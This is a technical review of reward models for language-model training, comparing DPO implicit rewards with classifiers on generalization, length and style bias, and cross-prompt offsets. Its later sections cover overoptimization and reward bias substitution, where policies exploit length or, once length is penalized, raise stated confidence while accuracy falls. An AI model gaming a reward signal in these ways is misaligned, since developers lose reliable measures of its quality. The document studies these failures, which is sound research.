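The argument also applies to classifiers, because they too can represent only some functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) finds that either RLHF or DPO can perform better, depending on whether the policy or the reward model is misspecified. It also gives an example in which RLHF needs far fewer preference pairs than DPO to learn a useful reward, although Razin and colleagues object that this example relies on unusual forms of reward model.

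The experiments also show little sign of misspecification. Both kinds of reward model that Razin and colleagues trained on real preference data ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly. Lin and colleagues report that the implicit reward fit its training data about as well as the classifier. Models of this size can express the preferences in the data, so the difference must lie in how they extend those preferences to new answers.

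### Learning words instead of meanings

Razin and colleagues attribute that difference to how a single training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data. A language model's output layer has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary, whereas a classifier applies a single list to every answer.

When answers are one token long, the hidden states are fixed, and the training pairs prefer "yes" to "no", DPO changes the weights for "yes" and "no" but not those for "certainly" and "nope". The implicit rewards of "certainly" and "nope" can then only rise or fall together, so the model never learns to prefer one to the other. Razin and colleagues prove that its accuracy on such unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training continues. The classifier can do better because "certainly" has a hidden state similar to that of "yes" and so gets a similar score.

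The implicit reward can be less accurate than random guessing on longer answers. The probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so making "yes" more likely takes probability from words that would fit in the same place, such as "certainly". Training can therefore lower the reward for a paraphrase of a chosen answer and raise it for a paraphrase of a rejected one.

In a small experiment, prompts asked four small language models whether they agreed with a statement. The chosen answers agreed, in phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected answers disagreed. On new prompts with the same phrases, the classifiers and the implicit rewards both ranked every pair correctly. When the researchers reworded the answers, the classifiers still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit rewards ranked only 2% correctly.

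They then trained both kinds on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs, starting from six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and using three seeds. GPT-4.1 paraphrased and translated the test answers.

| Test pairs | Implicit | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| The same, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| The same, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| The same, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
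| RewardBench math | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| RewardBench code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The classifier has a large lead on UltraFeedback, but this result supports the theory less strongly than the small experiment does. The classifier already led on the original answers, and paraphrasing lowered its performance by 6.5 points, about as much as the implicit reward's 6.7. Translation hurt the classifier more than the implicit reward. Razin and colleagues reply that held-out pairs also express familiar kinds of content in new words, which is plausible but makes the theory harder to test.

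On RewardBench's math and code sets, however, the implicit reward was ahead by 22 and 8 points, respectively. The code result fits the idea that a token-by-token score is good at catching small errors. The math result is harder to interpret because people wrote the correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model could do well by recognizing human style.

Two more variants, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, rule out simple explanations for the difference between classifiers and implicit rewards. A classifier that averaged the hidden states of the whole answer behaved like an ordinary classifier. An implicit reward trained and scored without a reference model, a test that forms part of the experiment proposed earlier, behaved like an ordinary implicit reward. It was still weak on reworded answers, and it matched or beat the classifier on math and code. In this setting,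 neither the strengths nor the weaknesses of implicit rewards come from the reference model.

These results disagree with those of Lin and colleagues in two places. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward 10.6 points behind the classifier, whereas Lin and colleagues found an average gap of 1.7 points across three models. On RewardBench's Reasoning section, which combines the math and code sets, Lin and colleagues' Gemma-2B classifier trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0% and the implicit reward 71.7%, whereas Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward ahead on math and code. The amount of training data may explain both disagreements, since Lin and colleagues used about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs, fifty times as many as Razin and colleagues. An implicit reward might need more data than a classifier to learn general preferences but less to learn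 to judge math and code.

### Whether this contradicts RM-Bench

In most of the datasets that Lin and colleagues used, a reward model is supposed to score higher the answer that a person or GPT-4 preferred, and those judges may themselves favor length and formatting. In RM-Bench, it is supposed to score the correct answer higher, and style varies independently of correctness. A reward model with a strong style bias can do well on the preference-based datasets because of that bias.

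In the four matched pairs of models, whether the classifier or the DPO model is more accurate depends on how often the label goes to the more elaborate answer. If that happens in a share $f$ of the answer pairs in a test set, a model's accuracy is $f$ times its published Easy accuracy plus $1-f$ times its published Hard accuracy. This calculation is not in the published work, and it leaves out pairs with equal styles. The classifier is more accurate when $f$ exceeds 56% for the models trained on HH-RLHF, 65% for StackExchange and 77% for Chatbot Arena. For Nectar, where the DPO model has the stronger style bias, the classifier is more accurate only when $f$ is below 44%.

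Nobody has reported $f$ for the datasets that Lin and colleagues used, so this shows only that the results can be reconciled. Style is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The policy trained with the classifier also did better on AlpacaEval, whose win rate corrects for length, and elaborate formatting does not explain the reversal on paraphrased answers of similar length.

RewardBench's Chat Hard section is a closer match to RM-Bench, since many of its wrong answers look good but respond to a slightly different request. DPO models do much better there than on the older sets. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scores 70.2% and SOLAR 68.6%, ahead of every classifier in the top 20 except ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, at 76.8%. On one subset, where the wrong answer responds to a similar prompt, Qwen scores 83.6% and SOLAR 80.6%, against 67.9% for ArmoRM and 31.3% for the classifier Starling-RM-34B. On pairs where a judge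 had simply rated one answer somewhat higher, Starling leads with 91.9%, and SOLAR scores 59.5%. These models differ in size and training data, and another DPO model, zephyr-7b-gemma, scores only 49.6% on the section.

Lin and colleagues ran their Gemma-2B models on the same section, which gives a matched comparison:

| Training data | Chat, implicit | Chat, classifier | Chat Hard, implicit | Chat Hard, classifier |
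|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 95.8 | 89.6 | 37.5 | 35.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 65.6 | 89.3 | 47.7 | 40.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 93.8 | 95.8 | 39.1 | 46.6 |

The implicit reward leads on two of the three training sets, but all six models do worse than guessing on Chat Hard. Chat Hard has 456 pairs, but Lin and colleagues probably scored the DPO models on only about a quarter of them, since the three implicit scores are all exact multiples of 1/128 and two of them are impossible with 456 pairs. If so, the differences between the two kinds of reward have a standard error of about 5 points, and even the largest, 7.5 points, could be due to chance.

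The HH-RLHF row does match one finding from RM-Bench. The implicit reward scores 24 points below the classifier on Chat, where the fuller answer is usually the preferred one, but scores higher on Chat Hard. The much larger Tülu 2 policy trained on HH-RLHF also favored plain answers, while its classifier favored elaborate ones.

The training settings differ as well:

| | Ivison and colleagues (models in RM-Bench) | Lin and colleagues | Razin and colleagues |
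|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (parameters) | 13 billion | 2 and 7 billion | 1 to 8 billion |
| Training pairs | 20,465 to 60,908 | About 22,000 to 115,000 | 2,000 |
| $\beta$ | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| DPO passes and learning rate | 3, $5\times10^{-7}$ | 2, $10^{-6}$ | 5, $10^{-6}$ |
| Classifier passes and learning rate | 1, $10^{-5}$ | 1, $5\times10^{-6}$ | 5, $10^{-6}$ |

The value of $\beta$ probably doesn't explain why the results differ, because Razin and colleagues varied it from 0.005 to 0.1 and found the same pattern. Model size is a less tested explanation, since neither later group trained a model as large as 13 billion parameters.

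How the classifiers were trained is a more likely cause. Lin and colleagues chose their classifiers' settings by a search, and Razin and colleagues made sure both kinds of model reached about the same training loss. The RM-Bench classifiers had neither safeguard. DPO's lead over them in Normal accuracy was too large to be chance on only two datasets, Nectar and Chatbot Arena, where the classifiers were close to guessing.

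## How length enters the implicit reward

Most of the tests so far scored answers written by another model or a person. The best documented weakness of the implicit reward appears when it scores the policy's own answers. This weakness comes from summing one term per token.

### When the sum favors long answers

Let $m(x,y)$ be the average log-ratio per token in an answer of $|y|$ tokens. The implicit reward is then

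$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\,|y|\,m(x,y).$$

If two answers have the same per-token average, the longer one scores higher when that average is positive and lower when it is negative. In RM-Bench, the long plain chat answers have on average nearly nine times as many tokens as the short ones. At that ratio, if both averages are positive, the short answer scores higher only if its average is nearly nine times as large as the long answer's. If both are negative, the long answer scores higher only if the short answer's average is nearly nine times as far below zero.

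The sign depends partly on whose answers the model is scoring. For answers drawn from some source $q$, the expected log-ratio of a whole answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_\theta).$$

The expected score is positive if training moved the policy closer to the source and negative if it moved the policy away. It cannot be negative on the policy's own answers, where the second term is zero, or positive on the reference model's answers, where the first term is zero.

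The second case explains why the implicit rewards of both the chosen and the rejected answers often fall during DPO training, which had puzzled several research groups. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that developers usually train the reference model on the chosen answers first. Those answers then resemble the reference model's own, so their average implicit reward has to drop as the policy moves away from the reference model. The DPO loss doesn't prevent this, because it depends only on the gap between the rewards of the chosen and rejected answers.

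The formula therefore allows DPO models to have opposite length biases. RM-Bench's answers are nearly all GPT-4o's, so a DPO run that moves the policy toward GPT-4o's way of writing will tend to give them positive average log-ratios and favor the long versions. A run that moves the policy away from that style will tend to do the reverse. This could be why the policy trained on HH-RLHF favored plain answers while the other three favored elaborate ones, but nobody has published the average log-ratios that would settle it. The labels alone would not have predicted the HH-RLHF policy's preference for plain answers, because the chosen answers in that dataset are slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*).

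A policy can acquire a length bias without learning anything about content. A language model ends an answer by producing a special end token. Suppose the reference model has a 2% chance of doing so at every position, and DPO changes only that chance. These invented cases show the effect on the log-ratio:

| Chance of ending | Each ordinary token | End token | 20-token answer | 200-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
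| 2% → 1% | +0.010 | −0.69 | −0.49 | +1.34 |
| 2% → 4% | −0.021 | +0.69 | +0.28 | −3.43 |

The first policy writes answers that average 100 tokens instead of 50, and it scores every long answer above every short one. The second has the opposite bias, and neither policy can distinguish true answers from false ones.

### Length on the policy's own answers

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In both datasets, the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (37.9 tokens against 35.2 for the summaries). But the trained policies wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and a smaller $\beta$ led to longer answers.

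They then used the trained models as reward models. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on answers from the preference data, so testing only on those answers would have missed the correlation that appeared on answers the policy had written. There, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in the score, a correlation of roughly 0.55 to 0.68.

Some of this correlation probably has nothing to do with a learned preference for length. When the policy writes an answer, the expected log-ratio at each position, given the text so far, is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which is never negative. The total therefore tends to rise with the answer's length, unless the gains are concentrated in the end token, as in the second invented case. This would happen even if every change to the policy were an improvement. The regression also seems to pool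 answers to many different prompts, so prompts that call for long answers may account for part of the result. Whatever the cause, ranking a policy's answers by this score partly ranks them by length.

Rafailov and colleagues repeated the analysis for Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They trained each with seven values of $\beta$, which gave different divergence budgets (how far the policy could move from the reference model). For answers that each policy wrote to held-out prompts, they fitted

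$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = \hat\gamma\,|y| + \epsilon,$$

where $\hat\gamma$ is the gain per token and $\epsilon$ is whatever length leaves unexplained. Length explained much more of the score for the smallest model than for the two larger ones, and more at small budgets than at large ones for every size. Their hypothesis is that a model with limited capacity, or little room to move, learns the simplest feature that separates chosen from rejected answers.

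Training in the earlier experiments fits this idea. On HH-RLHF, Park and colleagues found that answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's after only 10% of the first pass through the data. The policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. After that, only the length and the KL divergence kept rising.

By the same trend, the 13-billion-parameter policies in the RM-Bench comparison should depend less on length than these small models do, since they are larger and their $\beta$ of 0.01 allowed a large divergence. Three of them still strongly preferred elaborate answers, though that preference covers formatting as well as length.

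### Long attempts at one problem

Newer evidence comes from reasoning models, which write long solutions and are trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose final answers a program can check. In *LaSeR*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had one such model, Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B, attempt a single problem from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, 32 times. They added up the log-ratio token by token, using Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the model it was trained from, as the reference. The running total rose with the number of tokens in all 32 attempts, and longer attempts tended to end with higher scores. Wrong solutions are usually longer than correct ones in reasoning tasks, so ranking by this score would tend to put wrong solutions first.

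All 32 attempts answer the same prompt, so differences between prompts cannot explain the trend. But this is one problem and one model, and the model was not trained with DPO and its log-ratio had never been fitted to preference pairs. The argument about expected log-ratios also predicts this rise for a policy scoring its own text, since the end token is only one of very many terms in a long solution.

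*LaSeR* replaces the sum with a single term. The score is the log-probability, after the solution ends, of one preselected token that the model would otherwise never write, minus a constant that stands in for the reference model. Training pushes this score toward 1 for correct solutions and 0 for wrong ones. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored its own solutions with an average F1 of 79.6 across five sets of math problems, where F1 combines the accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions. A separate reward model with 72 billion parameters reached 80.0 on the same solutions. As with the reward models that answer "Yes", the score comes from one token at the end, so a longer solution adds no terms.

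The sum over tokens can work for mathematics, however, if it is trained to fit correctness. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) describes implicit reward models trained on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each. These models helped pick the best of several candidate solutions on MATH, a standard test set. If wrong solutions in the training data tend to be longer, the model would presumably learn to lower a wrong solution's score as it goes on. The log-ratio of Open-Reasoner-Zero had no comparable training.

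### A penalty for length

Park and colleagues tried to remove the length bias by changing the objective from which DPO follows. They subtract a charge of $\alpha$ per token from the reward:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The derivation then runs as before, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$. Solving for the reward that explains people's choices gives

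$$r(x,y) = \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

and the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_c)-\hat r(x,y_r)+\alpha(|y_c|-|y_r|)\big).$$

When the chosen answer is longer, the last term already accounts for part of the preference, so the pair has less weight in training than one whose chosen answer is shorter. To score answers with such a model, one would use the log-ratio alone, because adding $\alpha|y|$ would restore the preference for length that the penalty was meant to remove.

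The penalty kept the policies' answers close to the starting model's length. Penalized policies trained with a small $\beta$ wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO policies with $\beta = 0.5$, and their win rates were higher by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on the summaries. At equal $\beta$, the penalty raised the win rate slightly on HH-RLHF and lowered it slightly on the summaries, but neither change was statistically significant. GPT-4 was the judge, and a judge that does not favor long answers might have found a larger benefit.

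The penalty was much less effective at reducing length bias in the score. A strong penalty turned the score's correlation with length negative on the preference data, but all the models still had a significant length bias on the policies' own answers, and the range of 30% to 46% includes the penalized models. One reason may be that the penalty changes which policy DPO produces, while the score remains a sum of log-ratios.

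Rafailov and colleagues tested the same penalty at several divergence budgets. It did not stop the policy from degrading when it moved too far from the reference model, and it may have increased the degradation. At small budgets, the penalized model also did worse than the ordinary one. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) attributes the problem to DPO's optimization, proves that this optimization is sensitive to length, and changes how the loss treats likelihoods. The resulting policies wrote answers 10% to 40% shorter and performed better, especially in reasoning. These results are again evidence about how policies write answers, not about how the implicit reward scores them.

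### Why scores for different prompts are not comparable

Preference pairs cannot determine the offset between prompts, but the form of the implicit reward sets it to a particular value, which is rarely a useful one. For an optimal policy, this offset is $-\beta \log Z(x)$, where

$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

This quantity is large for prompts the reference model already handles well. Suppose the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 1$. The reference model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 1% of the time.

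| | $\beta\log Z(x)$ | Score of a correct answer | Score of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | 0.93 | +0.07 | −0.93 |
| Hard problem | 0.02 | +0.98 | −0.02 |

The correct answer leads by exactly 1 on each problem, but comparing scores across the two problems is misleading because the correct answer to the easy problem scores barely higher than the wrong answer to the hard one. A fixed cutoff of, say, 0.5 would discard every correct answer to the easy problem. Comparisons within a prompt are safe, including the gaps that Qi and colleagues used to select training pairs.

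Training also cannot force the log-ratio to equal the true reward. A correct answer to the easy problem would need a log-ratio of 1, so the policy would have to give correct answers a total probability of $0.9 \times 2.72$, or about 2.4, which is impossible. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work in which ignoring $Z(x)$ in this way damaged the policy's ability to write solutions.

Length makes comparisons across prompts still harder, because some prompts call for longer answers than others. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show that measurements pooled across prompts can mislead. They applied a published length correction to five ordinary reward models, and the average correlation between reward and length over all prompts on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But within single prompts, the four most advanced models ended up favoring shorter answers, and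 for three of them the correlation was stronger than before the correction. For implicit rewards, they recommend subtracting each prompt's average before measuring any bias.

### From judging pairs to choosing and training

When a reward model compares a fixed pair of answers, a small length bias matters only if the two are otherwise close. Choosing the best of many answers magnifies the bias, because the highest-scoring answer in a large group tends to be extreme in whatever the score measures. If scores and lengths follow normal distributions with the correlations that Park and colleagues found, the better-scoring of two answers is on average 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations longer than a typical answer, and the best of 16 is 1.0 to 1.2 longer.

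Reinforcement learning applies even more optimization pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect of optimizing against explicit reward models. They used one reward model as the "gold standard" in place of people, trained others on its labels, and then optimized against those imperfect copies. Too much optimization lowered the gold-standard score, an effect called overoptimization, whether they used reinforcement learning or picked the best of several answers.

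The policy that ended its answers half as often as the reference model shows what could happen with an implicit reward. Optimizing this reward with the same reference model and the same $\beta$ changes nothing, because the DPO policy is already the exact optimum for its own implicit reward. With a weaker penalty, the optimal policy is proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{k},$$

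where $k$ is the old $\beta$ divided by the new one. If the new $\beta$ is a third smaller, the average answer grows from 100 tokens to about 200. If it is half as large, longer answers become more probable without limit, and the optimal policy writes until something cuts it off. The implicit reward is the same in all three cases, and so is its accuracy on any set of fixed pairs.

DPO policies also suffer from overoptimization, even though DPO uses no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their policies' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence budget grew, the win rate rose and then fell, both for DPO and for two related methods. With large budgets, the policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The largest model, trained with one of the two related methods, showed little or no decline.

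Part of their explanation is that the preference pairs don't cover most possible answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The loss is at its minimum whenever the policy has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor relative to the reference model. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, a policy can meet this condition by giving them 50% each, or by giving them 5% each and putting 90% on C, which nobody has judged. An explicit reward model may also score C inaccurately, but RLHF has the penalty and the choice of when to stop as further safeguards, whereas in DPO any error in the implicit reward is already an error in the policy.

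### What happens when developers correct only length

Even if a correction removes the length bias, Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy may then exploit another feature that correlates with length, an effect they call reward bias substitution. In their main experiment, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning against a classifier and subtracted a penalty for each token. With the largest penalty, the average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The policy's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed the same in runs without the penalty, so the penalty caused both changes. A plausible reason is that expressing doubt takes extra words, which the penalty discourages.

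They did not run this experiment with DPO, but they extend the theory to it by treating the implicit reward as the reward model that a developer corrects. In the ideal case, Park and colleagues' penalty gives the same policy as subtracting a fixed amount per token from the implicit reward, which is the correction used in the experiment. Training on a fixed dataset may not reach that ideal, so the same harm is possible with penalized DPO but not established.

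Their central theorem concerns benchmarks made of fixed answers, among which they name RM-Bench. No score on such a benchmark can establish that a correction will succeed in training, even if the benchmark's builders know the true reward of every answer. The proof uses a toy case. The reward model adds up length, confidence and real quality, and the correction removes length. Removing it changes the average quality of the policy's answers by

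$$-\frac{\mathrm{cov}(\text{length},\text{quality})}{\beta},$$

where the covariance is that of the reference model's own answers. If the reference model's longer answers tend to be better, the correction lowers quality. If they tend to be worse, it raises quality. The benchmark's answers are the same in both cases, so its results are too. The theorem carries over to DPO when someone corrects the implicit reward after training. For penalties built into the DPO loss, Lamparth and colleagues expect the same conclusion but do not give a separate proof.

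The toy case proves only that a benchmark can fail in this way, but experiments suggest that the problem is common. Rafailov and colleagues compared how well policies wrote with how accurately the policies' implicit rewards ranked preference pairs. They found little or no correlation for DPO. One of the related methods had a weak positive correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. *Free Process Rewards* similarly reports that, in mathematics, the implicit reward model that was worst at picking solutions was the only one whose own solutions improved.

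These results concern the policy that supplies the score, and a policy trained on that score could behave differently. In the small experiment by Lin and colleagues, the more accurate scorer did train the better policy. But a lead of a few points on RM-Bench is weak evidence about what a policy would write after thousands of updates against the same reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers test this directly by optimizing against the reward, or picking the best of many answers, with at least two different reference models, and then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. None of the 30 published bias corrections they surveyed had enough of this evidence to rule out substitution.

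### Updating the reward model during training

Another response is to keep the reward model from going out of date. PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards), a 2025 method by Ganqu Cui and colleagues, does this for problems with checkable answers. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes it, the current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a program marks each as right or wrong. PRIME uses these marks to update an implicit reward model, whose log-ratios then give a reward for every token. Training combines these token rewards with the right-or-wrong reward for the whole answer, and compares each answer's reward with the average for the other answers to the same prompt. An offset such as $\beta\log Z(x)$ would cancel in that comparison because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

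Token-level rewards are the main benefit, since paying people to judge every step of a solution would be prohibitively expensive. Updating the reward model should also limit length bias, though the reward is still a sum over tokens. A reward model trained once would soon score answers unlike any in its training data, which is where Park and colleagues found the strongest link between reward and length. In PRIME, if padding started to raise scores without making answers more correct, the next batch would contain long wrong answers with high scores, and the update would lower those scores.

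Later methods change parts of this design. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adds up log-ratios over the steps of a task and uses the current policy as the reference model, so the score measures only how the reward model differs from the current policy. It also notes that PRIME works only when the outcome is a plain success or failure. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) keeps the updates that take little compute but aims to make each step's reward reflect the quality of that step more faithfully. All these methods depend on a reliable check of the outcome. No program can supply one for a chat answer, and fresh labels would have to come from people or another model, either of which may favor long answers.

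## Whether training data matters more than the kind of reward model

If labels can favor long answers, most of a reward model's style bias may come from the preference pairs, however the model computes its score. In that case, a developer who wants correctness to count for more than style should work on the data and worry less about choosing between a classifier and a DPO policy.

### Dividing the variation between data and form

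The matched pairs in RM-Bench are good evidence that training data matters more than the kind of reward model. Hard accuracy varies by 44 points among the four DPO policies and by 34 points among the four classifiers, but the two kinds of reward model differ by at most 20 points when trained on the same dataset.

A range depends only on the two most extreme models, so the calculation below uses all eight accuracies that Liu and colleagues published. It is a standard analysis of variance and does not appear in their work. It adds up the squared distances of the eight accuracies from their mean, then splits the total into three parts, which come from differences between datasets, the difference between DPO and classifiers, and datasets that affect the two kinds of model differently.

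| Accuracy | Dataset | Kind of reward model | Dataset acting differently on each kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 72% | 4% | 23% |
| Normal | 33% | 50% | 17% |

The training data account for most of the variation when style counts against the correct answer, but the kind of reward model accounts for more when the two answers have the same style. However, Normal accuracy varies little (from 54.2% to 64.3%), and any undertraining of the classifiers would appear here as an effect of the kind of model.

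The 23% comes mostly from Nectar, which gave the DPO policy a strong preference for elaborate answers and the classifier a much weaker one. A classifier's style bias therefore does not reliably predict the bias an implicit reward would learn from the same pairs.

### What curated data did for classifiers

In the 2024 RM-Bench results, Skywork AI's Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest average of any classifier, at 70.1%, and scored 46.6% on Hard. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new classifiers from the same company. The team trained them with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and focused on the data.

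The researchers collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and checked the labels in two stages. In the first, fewer than 20 annotators verified pairs over about nine months. The annotators had to look up factual claims with a search engine, and they had a language model run any code. Language models labeled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs in the prompt as examples. In each of eight rounds, the researchers trained a reward model on the machine-labeled pairs, tested it on the human-checked ones, and searched for new pairs like those it had ranked wrongly.

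The second stage processed the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human labor. Reward models from the first stage, including one trained only on human-checked pairs, tested whether each original label was plausible, and language models judged doubtful cases. This left about 26 million pairs. An experimental version of the largest model also used pairs from the discarded 14 million, with the chosen and rejected answers swapped.

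The last two columns of the next table apply the earlier split into a correctness signal and a style pull.

| Classifier | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Correctness signal | Style pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 | 75.4 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 90.3 | 78.0 | 54.8 | 74.4 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
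| V2, Qwen3 8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 | 82.6 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| V2, Llama 3.1 8B, with swapped pairs | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 | 1.75 | 0.23 |

On Llama 3.1 8B, Hard accuracy rose by 40 points from the 2024 classifier to its successor, the V2 model. That is twice the largest gap between DPO and classifiers on any dataset. The DPO policy trained on HH-RLHF got its high Hard accuracy by favoring plain answers, but the V2 model did not, since its accuracy is above 86% in every tier.

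Most of the improvement came from recognizing correct answers better. Hard accuracy would be about 57% with the 2024 model's correctness signal and the new model's style bias, but about 80% with the new signal and the old bias. All eight V2 models are more accurate on Easy than on Hard, so a bias toward longer and more formatted answers remains.

A gain this large could mean that test material leaked into the training data, especially since RM-Bench takes its prompts from public benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues removed every pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They then searched prompts and answers for runs as short as five words, used a language model to check the matches, and found no real contamination. A search for matching words could still miss a reworded test question.

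Their tests of older models also don't match the 2024 figures. The averages are up to 4.5 points higher, and one classifier, InternLM2-20B, scores 62.8% on Hard instead of 50.7%. Differences between the released benchmark and the version used in 2024 may be the reason, but the score gaps are too small to explain a 40-point gain.

### Why more data alone did not help

Adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the first training set produced almost no improvement. An 8-billion-parameter classifier trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which has 70 billion parameters, on the average of six benchmarks. Human-checked examples also mattered. After eight rounds, the average was 72.2 with the original labels, 74.2 when language models and a reward model filtered the pairs without human guidance, and 79.0 when they filtered them with human guidance. Swapping the labels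 of rejected pairs raised the average to 83.0.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues mention that, in early experiments, reward models trained on a mixture of pairs with opposite preferences tended to learn surface features such as text format. Presumably, the contradictory labels cancel out on content, leaving format as one of the few features that still predict the preferred response. The researchers left this finding out of their main results because they had not studied it enough.

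They also trained a classifier on each of 39 public preference datasets, using the same recipe. The classifiers' RM-Bench averages ranged from 51.6% to 73.5%. The two trained on collections of Chatbot Arena votes averaged only 55.6% and 58.4%, yet they were the most accurate of the 39 on another benchmark that uses Chatbot Arena votes, at 67.1% and 69.4%. So data that teach a model to predict people's votes can be poor at teaching it to prefer a correct answer to a polished one.

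The same experiment contains evidence that factors other than the data matter. With this recipe, training on a version of UltraFeedback gave an average score of 71.8%. In the 2024 results, Allen AI's classifiers trained on UltraFeedback scored 47.8% with 13 billion parameters and 62.8% with 70 billion. The copies of the dataset may differ in size and preparation, but the 24-point gap between the lowest and highest of these scores is larger than the spread across all 39 datasets, so the base model and training settings must account for much of it.

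This strengthens the suspicion that the 13-billion-parameter classifiers in the matched comparison were undertrained. The V2 series also shows how much the base model matters. The versions built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B are about the same size and were trained on the same 26 million pairs, but the Llama version's Hard accuracy is 16 points higher, for reasons that are unclear.

### When the request calls for a style

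In RM-Bench, style is a distraction, but a user may want a particular style, and a reward model that ignores style would fail that user. In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) test whether reward models, including two trained with DPO, can tell which style fits a request.

The benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers written by language models. The answers in a set respond to the same task but differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For math and code, automatic checks confirm that the answers are correct. A language model then writes a separate prompt for each answer, describing a situation in which that answer fits best. In one set about armed robbery, the prompt for a terse, formal answer asks for a definition to use in legal documents, while the prompt for a chatty one concerns a safety workshop for teenagers. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, making 12 prompts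 per set.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the fitting answer scores higher than another answer. Best-of-N accuracy is stricter and counts a success only if the fitting answer scores higher than all three others. A score that ignored the prompt would always rank the four answers in the same order, so it would get exactly 50% on pairwise accuracy and 25% on best-of-N accuracy, whatever style it favored.

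| Reward model | Kind | Pairwise | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | Classifier | 70.0 | 49.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 68.0 | 46.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B RM | Classifier | 62.7 | 39.3 |
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | Implicit reward | 55.4 | 31.1 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | Implicit reward | 54.5 | 29.9 |

The two implicit rewards are only about 5 points above a score that ignores the request. Seven of the eight classifiers tested have pairwise accuracies between 61.9% and 70.0%, and the eighth is at chance.

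The 14.6-point gap between Tülu 3 DPO and the best V2 classifier should not be credited to data alone. Among models based on Llama 3.1 8B, the Tülu 3 classifier leads Tülu 3 DPO by 7.3 points, half of that gap, and trails the V2 classifier by 5.3. Here the kind of reward model seems to matter at least as much as the data. However, Zhou and Li match the Tülu models only by base model, so different preference data may explain part of the 7.3 points.

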